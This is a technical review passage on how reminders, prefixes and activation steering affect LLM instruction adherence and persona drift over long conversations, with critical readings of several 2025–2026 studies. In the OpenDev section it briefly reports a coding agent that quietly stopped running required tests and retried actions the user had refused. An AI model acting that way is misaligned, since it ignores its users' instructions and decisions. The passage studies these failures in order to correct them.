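A program can pick out the instructions meant to last and put them at the front of the context on every turn. In *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to do this around the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B. A small classifier looks for requests such as "Keep all future answers under 200 words" and copies them into a dedicated prefix. The program then compares the rest of the history with the new question. It includes closely related exchanges in full, compresses the model's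 replies in loosely related ones, and leaves out the others.

| What the model receives | Instruction adherence (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Full history, original model | 5.76 |
| Selected history, no prefix | 1.95 |
| Prefix and all earlier replies | 6.63 |
| Prefix and no earlier replies | 7.89 |
| Prefix and selected history | 8.18 |

The jump from 1.95 to 8.18 with the prefix is weak evidence about the effect of position, because a search for exchanges related to the new question tends to drop a rule about length, so the model never receives it. The classifier can also miss instructions. It caught 89% of the lasting instructions in a test set, and when Hong and colleagues simulated missing all of them, adherence fell to about 2. Adding an irrelevant entry to the prefix did much less damage.

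Removing the model's earlier replies raised adherence from 6.63 to 7.89, which fits the idea that old replies compete with instructions. The comparison between 5.76 and 6.63 is the closest to a test of placement, but the method had also fine-tuned the model, which could have affected the result. The prefix also hardly moves an instruction from the first message, since it is already near the top of the full history.

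The obvious missing condition would put the recognised instructions right before the new question. Laddha and colleagues' results suggest that this might work better than a prefix for a Qwen 3 model, at least when another message contradicts the instruction. Ni's results suggest that the best position could also depend on the text being placed. Placement can matter a great deal, but no position is best for every model or task, so developers have to test placement with the model and instruction they plan to use.

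## Reminders during a conversation

By turn 10, the maths tutor's rule about short answers may be thousands of tokens back. A reminder repeats the rule right before the next reply. This can help because many models follow recent text more readily, as Laddha and colleagues found when instructions in separate messages conflicted. The conversation then contains the rule twice, often in messages with different roles, so the reminder's effect may not come only from its position.

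A developer can send a reminder once, on a fixed schedule, or after an event such as an overlong answer. The developer also has to decide whether to keep each reminder in the history. A reminder that stays gets further from the newest reply as the conversation continues, just as the original rule did, and scheduled reminders accumulate in the context.

### Reminders at fixed points

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues tested scheduled reminders and proposed a mathematical model of drift to explain the results. They had language models play customers in simulated conversations with a shop or an airline. Each customer had a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and the reminders restated that goal in rounds 4 and 7.

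To measure drift, they compared each model with GPT-4.1, which had the same goal and conversation history. If q_t(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to a token y in round t, and p_t(y) is GPT-4.1's probability for it, the divergence is

D_t = Σ_y q_t(y) log(q_t(y) / p_t(y))

This value is zero when the two models agree exactly, and large when the tested model assigns high probability to tokens to which GPT-4.1 assigns low probability. It measures distance from GPT-4.1, so a model that follows every instruction in a different style can still score badly. As a check, another OpenAI model, o1, rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the customer's goal.

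| Model playing the customer | Divergence, without and with reminders | Change | Rating, without and with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83, 5.39 | −7.5% | 2.84, 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82, 6.38 | −6.5% | 2.86, 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88, 6.07 | −11.8% | 2.69, 3.42 |

These averages include the rounds before the first reminder, so the effect on later rounds was probably larger. For most models, divergence dropped right after a reminder, though it sometimes rose again later. Without reminders, divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range.

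So much for the observations. Dongre and colleagues interpret them as a process that settles at an equilibrium:

D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

Here g is the systematic change from one round to the next, η_t is random noise no larger than ε, and δ_t is the strength of any reminder. The equilibrium D* is the level at which divergence stops changing on average. If a fraction λ of the distance from D* remains after each round, they derive the bound

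|D_t − D*| ≤ λ^t |D_0 − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

where δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. The first term shrinks as the starting point stops mattering, and the second allows for noise. They take the bound to show that reminders lower the equilibrium when δ̄ is greater than ε. But in that case the second term is negative, and after enough rounds the bound would require a distance below zero. The bound therefore fails in the very case it is supposed to explain.

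If drift follows the recurrence, a reminder of strength δ in every round lowers the long-run level of divergence by δ/(1 − λ). A single reminder lowers divergence by δ at first, but only by δλ^k after k more rounds, so its effect always wears off.

Dongre and colleagues tested this account with an eight-round rewriting task in which the user pushed the language model to break rules about length, tone and bullet points. They fitted a line to the change in divergence against its current level and took a negative slope as evidence of a force pulling the language model back. However, random variation around a fixed average also produces a negative slope, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. For purely random values the slope is −1. Without reminders, the slopes were −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for Llama 70B and −1.43 for Llama 8B, so there may be no pull.

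The estimated equilibria also give the theory little support. Reminders lowered the estimate for Llama 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for Llama 70B from 14.8 to 15.7. There were also too few rounds to rule out a slow decline like the one Canaverde and colleagues measured over 50 rounds. The results are still evidence that restating a goal helps somewhat in short conversations. However, the study did not test an unrelated message at the same points, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the goal and how much from the interruption.

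### Information or interruption

Serval (2026) made that comparison on a much simpler task in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B received records one at a time. For each, it had to give the number of records so far, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code it had already seen. With no added text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs of 400 steps, so extra text can evidently do harm by itself.

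The model seemed to count by continuing from its own previous answer. When Serval secretly raised one of the model's past counts by 10, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs.

In the main test of reminders, irrelevant text again preceded every record for 200 steps. The reminder was "last valid counter = N", and an outside program supplied the correct number. None of the added text stayed in the history, so the model could read its own earlier answers but not earlier reminders.

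| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counting error | Answers with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Neutral text of equal length, at every step | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Exact reminder, at every step | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Exact reminder, once after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

The neutral text and the repeated reminder had the same length, position and schedule, so the difference in their effects must come from their content. An interruption alone did not help. The obvious explanation is that the reminder contained the correct number, although it also sounded more like an instruction than the neutral text did.

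Recurrence mattered too. After a single reminder, the 15 runs with an error went as follows:

- In four, the count recovered and stayed correct to the end.
- In four, it stayed correct for at least five steps but went wrong again later.
- In five, it never recovered.
- In one, it recovered for fewer than five steps.
- In one, the error came too late to judge.

In the five runs without recovery, the model continued from its own wrong number even though the right one was in its immediate context. In the other runs, the count recovered at the next step. The reminder was gone after that, so a lasting recovery had to come from the model's corrected answer.

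The comparison between one reminder and many is imperfect because the repeated reminder started before any error, so it could prevent mistakes as well as repair them. But repetition can repair errors too. When Serval tried repeated reminders on the counts raised by 10, this time without irrelevant text, all 20 runs were correct again within two steps.

This reminder had an unusual advantage because it almost gave the model the answer and contained a new number each time. Telling a tutor to be brief only repeats what is already in the context. A closer parallel is Serval, which repeated the rules of the task before every record. In all eight of these runs, the model made a mistake about repeated codes within 25 steps, whereas it made none that early without the repetition. The count also failed in six of the eight. A reminder can also help with the thing it mentions and disrupt something else.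 Listing the codes already seen cut mistakes about repeated codes by roughly three quarters but broke the count in all 20 runs.

### A reminder at the end of a prompt

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) reports much larger benefits from reminding models about formatting, but its main comparison changed several things at once. Three models received single prompts with a formatting instruction and an extra task. Adding five maths problems reduced compliance from 86–89% to 67–72%. Compliance was 93–100% in another version, which ended with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above".

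That version also made the formatting instruction more prominent by moving it to the top, under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION". It left out the writing task that originally came with the instruction, which gave the model less to do. So the closing reminder may explain only a small part of the gain.

A smaller experiment by Mittal compared otherwise identical prompts with and without the closing reminder. Each prompt had one to five formatting instructions. On average, the reminder raised the share of replies that followed all the instructions by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1, but individual results varied widely. With five instructions, the reminder lowered DeepSeek's score from 70% to 40% when the prompt had one maths problem, and raised it from 50% to 80% when there were three. Each of these scores comes from only ten prompts, so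 chance could account for much of the variation. The averages suggest that a general reminder helps a little, if at all.

Adding one maths problem reduced compliance with a required closing phrase by 17 to 50 points, but had little effect on bans on commas or particular words. In one case, o4-mini had to end with "Peace!" and write nothing after it, but it finished a rap with the word and then summarised a news article. A ban applies to every token, whereas a closing phrase matters only at the end, which may be hundreds of tokens after any reminder. Even a reminder placed just before the reply may therefore be too far from the point where the model has to follow the instruction.

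### Repetition against the model's own record

The simplest schedule is to repeat a rule in every user message. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) compared this with giving the rule only in the first message. They used 28 rules, such as "Respond using bullet points", in conversations of 10, 25 and 50 rounds. The earlier replies were prewritten, and either all followed the rule or all broke it. They scored only the model's reply to the last message.

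| Share of final replies that followed the rule | Earlier replies broke it: rule given once | Earlier replies broke it: rule in every message | Earlier replies followed it: rule given once | Earlier replies followed it: rule in every message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 14% | 11% | 66% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 48% | 51% | 70% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21% | 34% | 68% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 53% | 81% | 90% |

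Repeating the rule raised compliance by 3 to 18 points for three of the four models. Whether the earlier replies had followed the rule made a difference of 21 to 52 points. When the models never received the rule but the earlier replies had followed it, 49% to 55% of final replies complied. For three of the models, this rate was higher than when every message included the rule but the earlier replies had broken it.

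This gives a developer a reason to remind the model early, before bad answers build up in the history. But a developer who can rewrite the old answers could get some of the same benefit at any time.

How long a one-off reminder lasts may also depend on its content. *ContextEcho* (2026) describes long coding sessions in which the model's persona drifted. A single inserted message that restated the model's identity and a formatting rule, with a worked example, still had nearly its full effect late in the session. The effect of reinserting the model's goal faded towards the level of sessions with no intervention. Stating the identity and the rule twice, at the start and right before the test question, restored the model's original manner just as well without the worked example. Scheduled reminders can also leave gaps. When Leins and colleagues reminded a model of its role as a student, its scores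 fell mainly in the intervals without a reminder.

### Waiting for a mistake

A program can save tokens by repeating a rule only after the model breaks it. Robinette and colleagues tested this by inserting one reply that broke the rule into conversations where all the model's earlier replies had followed it. The model then answered several more questions before the test. Whenever their program detected a violation, it added the rule to the next user message, where it stayed in the conversation history.

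A reminder that repeated the rule raised Gemma 2 27B's compliance from 46% to 78%, but the other three models gained only 4 to 7 points. Adding an explanation of what was wrong with the previous reply changed the results by about two points at most. When the reminder also included a corrected version of the reply, three of the four models did worse than with the plain reminder. One reason is that some rules ban a word, and explaining the mistake can put that word back into the context.

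They also tried a method without any reminder text, called instruction-guided attention. It computes attention over the instruction and over the rest of the conversation separately, then mixes the two outputs:

o = 0.6 × o_instruction + 0.4 × o_rest

The instruction's part keeps a weight of 60% however long the conversation gets, which resembles Li's separate route for the system prompt but requires no training. This method gave the best result for Gemma 2 27B, with 83% compliance compared with 46% without any repair. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 79%" is this gain of 37 percentage points expressed in relative terms. With Gemma 7B, the method lowered compliance from 57% to 41%, mainly because the model often avoided answering. A weight of 80% on the instruction made that model write gibberish.

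None of these tests compared a triggered reminder with the same reminder sent on a schedule, so they do not show that waiting for a mistake is better. Waiting also lets at least one bad reply into the history, unless the program removes it.

### Reminders in a coding agent

OpenDev is an open-source agent that writes code and runs commands for a user. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes how its system prompt lost influence in sessions with more than 15 tool calls. An agent with instructions to run tests after every edit would do so at first and then quietly stop. OpenDev now sends short reminders when a program detects one of eight situations:

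- A tool has failed and the agent has not tried again.
- The agent has read files or searched five or more times in a row.
- It is retrying an action that the user refused.
- It is about to finish with items left on its to-do list.
- It is still working after completing every item.
- The user has approved a plan, but the agent has not started on it.
- Results from a helper agent are waiting for it.
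- It has ended with an empty message.

The program runs the check after a tool has finished and before the next call to the model. For example, if the agent tries to stop with one task unfinished, the program adds a message that names the task. The model reads this message last before deciding what to do. The reminder stays in the message list, so the model can normally read it in later calls too.

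The trigger also determines the content. OpenDev first used a general "try again" message after every error. It now has separate messages for six kinds of error. After a failed edit, for example, the message advises reading the file again before retrying. Bui reports that this substantially improved recovery. The specific messages are sent at the same point as the general one was, so the improvement, if it holds up, would be due to their content.

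Before OpenDev limited its reminders, some appeared at every step and the agent got stuck responding to them. The program now sends a reminder about unfinished tasks at most twice and one about a failed tool at most three times, then lets the agent move on. A reminder at every step worked perfectly in Serval's counting task, but those reminders gave the current count, while repeating a reminder to finish gives the agent no new information.

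OpenDev sends these reminders as user messages because, according to Bui, the model followed them more reliably than system messages late in a session. Bui bases this on engineering experience and gives no compliance rates or controlled comparison. The description is also inconsistent, since Bui writes elsewhere that OpenDev sends advice on recovering from errors as a system message. User messages may not suit every model. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss followed a policy at the end of the context more often when the policy came as a developer message than as a user message.

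## Experiments that vary timing and content together

Serval's counting task came close to varying timing and content together. It tested the correct count given once and given at every step, but neutral text only at every step. A complete test would add a condition with neutral text given once, to show whether repetition changes the effect of both texts in the same way.

### What a fair comparison needs

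In a crossed design, each version of the content appears at each time. If a tutor instead always gets a short reminder at turn 2 and a long one at turn 10, a difference in their effects could come from the length or the turn.

The number of interventions should also be equal across conditions. This is easy with a fixed schedule but hard with a trigger, because conversations that drift more set off more messages. One solution is to run conversations in pairs. Whenever the trigger fires in one conversation, the other receives the same message at the same turn. Only the first conversation then gets messages in response to its own drift.

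For steering, the added vectors should have the same length. Adjusting them until their effects are equal would erase the difference in content that researchers want to measure. For text, the closest equivalent is matching message length.

Delivering a neutral message or a random vector at the same times shows how much of the effect any interruption would have produced. The choice of when to measure can also favour one timing. If researchers score only the last reply, a late intervention benefits from being recent. If they score the replies right after each intervention, the replies to late interventions come from longer conversations, so it is safest to score at both points.

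### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests two reminders on the maths tutor, each just before turn 2 or turn 10, and counts how many of the next five replies are short. These numbers are invented:

| Reminder | Before turn 2 | Before turn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| "Be brief" | 50% | 40% |
| "Use at most five sentences" | 80% | 60% |

In this test, content matters more than timing. The main effect of timing is the difference between the column averages, 65% − 50% = 15 points. The main effect of content is the difference between the row averages, 70% − 45% = 25 points. Timing and content also interact, because giving the reminder early adds 20 points for the specific reminder but only 10 for the vague one.

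Suppose the developer uses turn 40 as the late time instead of turn 10, and the rates there are 20% for the vague reminder and 30% for the specific one. The effect of timing grows to 65% − 25% = 40 points, while the effect of content shrinks to 55% − 35% = 20 points. The ranking has reversed, although the reminders are the same. The developer could reverse it again by replacing "Be brief" with "Explain every step in full". Whether timing outweighs content therefore depends on how far apart the times are and how different the contents are.

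Steering in opposite directions can also hide an effect of timing. Suppose unsteered answers average 200 words, and a steering vector changes that by 100 words at turn 2 but only 50 at turn 10. At turn 2, steering towards short answers gives 100 words and steering towards long ones gives 300. At turn 10, the lengths are 150 and 250. Steering at turn 2 changes the length twice as much, but the average is 200 words at both turns, so the main effect of timing is zero and the difference appears only in the interaction between timing and direction.

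### Scheduled and triggered corrections

Leins and colleagues ran the most direct comparison so far, using simulated students. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) played a student with strong or moderate ADHD symptoms in 1,200 conversations about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, and there were 200 conversations in each of six conditions. After every four turns, the same four models rated the student's recent messages on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. Without any correction, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

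Four of the conditions formed a 2×2 design. The corrections were either scheduled (after turns 8, 16 and 24) or triggered by a change of about 4.3 points or more since turn 4. They contained either the full description of the persona or a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt.

In a fifth condition, which was always triggered, a separate model compared the student's symptoms with their level at turn 4. It then wrote a two- to four-sentence instruction about any behaviours that were now too weak or too strong.

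| Condition | Median number of messages | Score at turn 4 and turn 28 | Decline per four turns, after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 27.5, 7.6 | 2.39 |
| Scheduled reminder | 3 | 26.9, 10.9 | 1.86 |
| Triggered reminder | 5 | 26.6, 10.6 | 1.74 |
| Scheduled full persona | 3 | 26.3, 13.2 | 1.56 |
| Triggered full persona | 4 | 26.2, 12.9 | 1.47 |
| Triggered, behaviour-specific | 3 | 26.6, 18.9 | 0.32 |

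All five kinds of correction slowed the decline. Within the 2×2 design, neither scheduled nor triggered messages had a clear advantage, with a difference in slope (scheduled minus triggered) of −0.11 points per four turns (95% interval −0.29 to 0.08). Repeating the full persona worked modestly better than sending a reminder, with a difference in slope (reminder minus full persona) of −0.28 (−0.46 to −0.10). There was no sign of an interaction between timing and content. Behaviour-specific instructions slowed the decline by 87% compared with no correction and worked clearly better than both other kinds of triggered message.

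This result favours content, but the 2×2 part is weaker evidence for that than it appears from the two headline numbers. Over the 20 turns after turn 8, a difference of 0.28 adds up to 1.4 points on the 54-point scale, and a difference of 0.11 to about half a point. The intervals overlap so much that the gap between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The two messages were also similar in content, since both pointed the model to the same persona. The full description was much longer, and no condition used a neutral message of either length.

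The range of timings was also narrow. Leins and colleagues compared scheduled with triggered delivery, but not early with late, and no correction came before turn 8. The trend after that turn accounts for only about 12 of the 20 points lost without correction, so roughly 8 points were lost before any correction could have helped.

The trigger was also so sensitive that the triggered reminder usually fired at all five opportunities, so this part of the experiment mostly compared three reminders with five. The extra reminders could have hidden a disadvantage of waiting for drift. Leins and colleagues recognise this and recommend that future tests use equal numbers of reminders.

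The 87% figure is the strongest evidence that content matters, but it is hard to interpret. The behaviour-specific condition added a second model, a look at the recent conversation and a list of the symptoms that had changed. The instructions targeted the same 18 symptoms that determined the score, so the score may overstate how much the student improved in general. There was also no scheduled version, so we don't know how well these instructions would work without a trigger.

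Leins and colleagues conclude that monitoring seems more useful for deciding what to correct than when to correct it. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), a study of when to interrupt autonomous agents, likewise recommends treating the two as separate prediction problems.

### The effect of a recent message

The same experiment shows signs of a larger timing effect. Under the three-message schedule, half of the intervals between ratings included a message. With reminders, the score fell by an average of 0.55 points across intervals with a message and 4.77 points across intervals without one. With the full persona, it rose by an average of 0.82 points across intervals with a message and fell by 5.19 points across intervals without one.

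This comparison is confounded because the intervals without a message include the one between turns 4 and 8, when the score dropped steeply in every condition. If that first drop was about 8 points, as the trend without correction implies, the score fell by roughly 3 to 4 points per remaining interval without a message. That is still much more than the change across intervals with a message, though position in the conversation could explain part of the difference.

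Leins and colleagues later ran 400 more conversations with five scheduled messages instead of three. At turn 24, the five-message group scored 3.4 points higher than the three-message group with reminders and 4.6 points higher with the full persona. The five-message group had received a message after turn 20, while the three-message group had received none since turn 16. By turn 28, when both groups had just received a message, the gaps had shrunk to 1.3 and 0.3 points. The extra messages seem to have helped mainly while they were recent. These groups came from separate runs, so this comparison is less reliable than the main one.

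Recency would also explain why, in the main results, triggered messages did better than scheduled ones at turns 16 and 24, when the scheduled groups had gone longest without a message. At those turns, having a recent message made a bigger difference than the choice between a reminder and the full persona made at the end (about 2.3 points). Behaviour-specific instructions had a larger benefit than either.

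### Crossed designs within a single reply

Researchers can vary position and content with more control within one reply. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door. They stopped its reasoning at 240 points and tried three sentences at each. The first said that the model's second-choice move was correct, the second supported its current choice, and the third was similar in form but named no move.

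The neutral sentence changed the model's choice 9.6% of the time. The sentence arguing for the second choice succeeded every time when the model had put less than 70% probability on the move it would eventually make, but only 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. These figures exclude cases where the sentence recommended the eventual move. The sentence also worked less well later in the reasoning. Confidence tends to rise as the model reasons, but after Okcu and colleagues accounted for position, confidence still predicted resistance, though more weakly.

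Content clearly mattered more than timing here, but the content ranged from an empty remark to a direct statement of which move to make. Timing still made a real difference, apparently in part because the model had often chosen a move before a late sentence arrived. The tutor has no single decision like this to make, so a late reminder about style would not necessarily be less effective for the same reason.

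*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test with steering. It edited the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at a single step of its reply to a school-maths question, and varied which step that was. The edit changed either the one internal feature most associated with reasoning or the top ten. Earlier edits worked better in both cases. Both versions push the model towards reasoning, so the test varies timing widely but content very little.

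### Evidence and mediation over several turns

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) crossed six schedules with five prompts in four-round conversations. The schedules set when misleading documents appeared, for example only early, only late or in every round. The prompts told the model how to handle conflicting evidence and always came in the last two rounds.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of final recommendations rated dangerous ranged from 56% to 75% depending on the schedule. Averaged over schedules, it fell from 67% to 35% when the prompt allowed the model to express uncertainty. The prompt's wording therefore had a larger effect on this model than the documents' timing. None of the prompts helped for Llama-3-8B.

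The rates are unreliable because the small model that rated the answers overstated the danger about threefold compared with people. The study varied the timing of the problem but not the timing of the correction, so it cannot show whether the helpful prompt would have worked better in the first round.

The best timing may also depend on what the intervention has to do. In *SoCRATES* (2026), language models mediated conflicts between other parties. Their messages helped most early on when they had to calm emotions or change fixed positions. They helped more towards the end when the difficulty was a long or complicated conversation, where a summary is useful. This looks like an interaction between timing and content, but the mediators seem to have chosen when to intervene, and an early calming message differs from a late summary in both.

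### Different neurons on the same schedule

In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) held the timing of steering fixed and changed its content. They had Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, play someone texting a friend. Raising the activation of one neuron made the character more distant, and lowering it was meant to make the character warmer. They switched between raising and lowering it from one reply to the next, following a schedule set in advance.

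The control applied the same schedule to a random neuron in the same layer. In both cases, the added vector was 30% of the typical length of an activation. Three language models rated how distant each reply was, without being told which neuron had been active. They judged that the target neuron had moved the character in the right direction in 18 to 21 of 24 planned mood changes, compared with 7 to 9 for the random neuron. On alternating schedules, the average change between replies was 1.40 points on a five-point scale for the target neuron, 0.77 for the random one and 0.65 without steering.

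The two neurons had the same steering schedule and strength, so the difference must come from the direction of the steering. This is a better control than a comparison with no steering, which cannot rule out that any disturbance of that size would make the character less friendly. However, each version of the conversation kept its own earlier replies, so the later differences include the effects of a different history.

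The planned changes also had unequal effects. Replies on "cool" turns scored 3.1 to 3.4 for distance, while those on "warm" turns scored 1.4 to 1.6, about the same as without steering. Because the character was already friendly, the schedule in effect switched a distant manner on and off. One side effect of the distant manner was that the character sometimes replied "Who cares about math" when asked for 9 times 6.

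Chawla and Dhiman tested only a few short conversations, after choosing the neuron and its strength by trial and error. They also did not compare conversations given the distant push early with conversations given the same push late. The experiment is good evidence that direction matters when timing is fixed, but it does not measure how much timing matters.

### Steering the first reply or the second

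In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) tested earlier and later steering separately. They had Llama-3.1-8B play a buyer negotiating with a seller played by Mistral-7B. Llama replied twice, and they steered neither reply, only the first, only the second, or both. They derived the steering direction from examples of cooperative and uncooperative bargaining.

Chebrolu and colleagues define the labels for these conditions by Llama's first and second replies when they describe the procedure, but their notes under the negotiation results refer to two agents, an initiator and a responder. They steered only Llama, so the definition by reply must be the right one. The table uses that definition to show how often the buyer's language had each feature.

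| Feature of the buyer's language | Neither reply steered | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 18% | 39% | 44% | 51% |
| Hedging | 25% | 34% | 43% | 48% |
| Apologies | 10% | 19% | 28% | 36% |
| Indirect requests | 12% | 26% | 39% | 45% |
| Directness | 47% | 35% | 26% | 21% |
| Dismissiveness | 22% | 17% | 12% | 8% |

Chebrolu and colleagues found no significant difference between steering both replies and steering only the second. They take this as a sign that steering affects each agent separately, but that cannot follow if only one agent was steered. The result suggests instead that steering the first reply added little once the second was steered. Even that is uncertain, because all six features moved a little further with both replies steered, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect may already have been near its maximum.

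The two middle columns are more useful for studying timing because each involves one steered reply, with the same direction and strength. Steering the second reply had the larger effect on all six features. However, it is unclear from the tables whether the percentages cover both of Llama's replies or only the last. If they cover both, this is a fair comparison of earlier and later steering. If they cover only the last, the "only the first" column shows how much of the effect remained one reply later, and recency could explain the whole gap. Chebrolu and colleagues do not report a statistical test of this difference.

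They also ran conversations about personal problems, using a direction for emotional support or disclosure. Whether they steered both of Llama's replies or neither, about 78% of replies were positive in tone. People rated a sample of these conversations, and replies seemed most natural when only the first was steered. But each condition had only 10 to 38 rated items, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Each task used a single direction, so the design varied timing but not content within a task.

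### The missing comparison

The central experiment would test each steering direction at each turn. No published experiment appears to do this, though several studies contain parts of it.

*Latent-IM* (2026) applied a separate vector for each of several conversational moves to the same contexts in a speech model. Each vector mainly increased its intended move, with an average score of 0.66 for that move. The experiment varied content but not timing, because it did not try any vector at another point in the same conversation.

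In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched the target style midway through conversations of 5, 16 and 24 turns. They compared a prompt, a steering vector and their own method, which stores a text's keys and values in the cache at selected layers. The score was the match with the new style minus the match with the old one.

| Method | Qwen3-30B, all lengths | Qwen3-30B, 24 turns | Llama-3.1-8B, all lengths | Llama-3.1-8B, 24 turns |
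|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.44 | 0.34 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Steering vector | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 | 1.38 |
| Stored keys and values | 0.82 | 0.65 | 1.52 | 1.34 |

Every method was less successful in the longest conversations, which suggests that an established style is harder to replace. But later changes always came in longer conversations, so the study cannot separate the effect of when the style changed from the effect of how much text came before and after the change. Liu and colleagues also did not swap the order of the two styles in a way that would isolate timing.

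*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes the steering direction at every turn. Before each reply, the model predicts which personality traits the situation calls for, and the method adds a matching mix of vectors. For example, a food-truck owner with a long queue and a broken generator should sound overwhelmed. A judge preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model.

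That advantage could come from the traits themselves or from using them at the right moments. Feng and colleagues could separate the two by using the same mixes of traits in a shuffled order. If the shuffled version did equally well, matching the traits to the moment would have added nothing. Testing one constant mix would show whether the mix needs to change at all.

For the tutor, a minimal test could use one vector for brevity, one for encouragement and one random vector, all of the same length. Researchers would apply each vector to a single reply, at either turn 2 or turn 10. In all six conditions, they would score brevity and encouragement in the steered reply, the next reply and the reply at turn 20. Chawla and Dhiman's set-up would be even easier to adapt, since it already has a target neuron and a matched random one. They would only have to keep the sign of the intervention fixed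 and apply it to either early or late replies.

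## How brief steering affects text written after it stops

A developer can steer the maths tutor while it processes a single token, then switch the steering off, and the rest of the reply may still change. Several experiments have measured this, but only in single replies to single prompts. They can show that an effect lasts long after steering stops, but not that it carries over into the next turn.

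### From an edited token to a different first word

A model chooses the first token of its reply from the activation at the last prompt token. Adding a vector there can change that choice, because the model turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. Raising one token's score by s multiplies its probability by e^s relative to all the others.

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to a number, 5% to the word "Let" and 35% to everything else. If steering raises the score of "Let" by 4, its weight is multiplied by e^4 ≈ 54.6, from 5 to 273. The probability of "Let" becomes 273 / (60 + 273 + 35), or 74%.

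*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* describes a similar shift in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt asked for answers to school-maths questions without any explanation, and the most likely first tokens were "$", "16" and "12". The researchers edited one internal feature at the first step only. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits an activation into many parts, only a few of them active at once. After the edit, the most likely first token was "Let", which usually leads into a calculation, whereas a reply that opens with "16" is nearly over. Accuracy rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, and the average reply grew from 17 tokens to 83.

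### Two routes to the rest of the reply

The steering is already off when the model writes its second token. Any further effect has to come through the generated text, which so far is only the first token, or through the cached keys and values of the last prompt token.

Brief steering affects later text through the words only if it changes which token the model picks, so this influence comes in jumps. If the model always picks the most likely token, raising "Let" from 5% to 30% doesn't change the text when a number is still more likely. Steering can also act through the cache, even when the words are identical. This influence is gradual, but it can be diluted like a system prompt's, so it tends to fade as the reply grows.

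Researchers could separate the two by swapping the opening words and the cache independently:

| | Unsteered opening words | Steered opening words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cache | No effect | Effect of the text |
| Edited cache | Effect of the cache | Combined effect |

Vitenko reran identical answers to compare the two caches in the right-hand column and found little difference, but an edit at the last prompt token might behave differently from edits at paragraph breaks.

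### When an edited token can replace a prompt

A prompt acts only at the start and still shapes the whole reply. Zhu and Zhu therefore asked whether editing an existing token could have the same effect on attention as adding a new one. Their first result covers a single attention unit in one layer. Let t be the last token of a request and p a prompt token added after it. Their attention weights are a_t and a_p, and their values are u_t and u_p. Steering t can replace p if t ends up with the weight and value

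a′_t = a_t + a_p

u′_t = (a_t u_t + a_p u_p) / (a_t + a_p)

If t has a weight of 3 and p a weight of 1, the steered token t needs a weight of 4. Its new value must be three quarters its old value and one quarter p's value. It then contributes what the two tokens contributed together, so the output of the attention unit is the same.

A single vector has to produce both changes, because the model computes a token's key and value from the same activation. This is possible if some direction changes how strongly the current query attends to the token without changing the token's value. The condition is easy to meet for a single attention head, because a value contains far fewer numbers than an activation.

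A stricter requirement is that the query and all the other activations stay fixed. The proof also leaves out normalisation and the encoding of token positions. In practice, the query changes with every new token. The match stays exact if this change is at right angles to two particular directions. Otherwise, the error is at most proportional to how far the query has moved along them. Longer prompts and more steered tokens can add more such directions.

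Measurements on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, were consistent with this account. The error grew as the query moved away from the matching set, and tended to be larger with more tokens. A real layer also has many attention heads, and no single vector may work for all of them.

The matching vector also depends on the particular prompt and query. Zhu and Zhu tested behaviour with ordinary steering directions instead. On safety prompts, these pointed partly the same way as the matching vectors. The theorem is therefore a reason to try brief steering but does not predict how well it will work.

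### Exchanging duration for strength

A similar calculation gives the rate of exchange between steered tokens and strength:

β* = λ Σ a_i / a_j

The sum runs over the steered tokens, each with strength λ, and β* is the matching strength at token j alone. Suppose four tokens have attention weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and λ is 0.1. The weights add up to 1, so matching the effect of steering all four by steering only the first token takes a strength of 0.1 × 1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Steering only the last token takes a strength of 1. The matching strength depends on how much attention each token receives, so it can't be worked out from the number of steered tokens alone.

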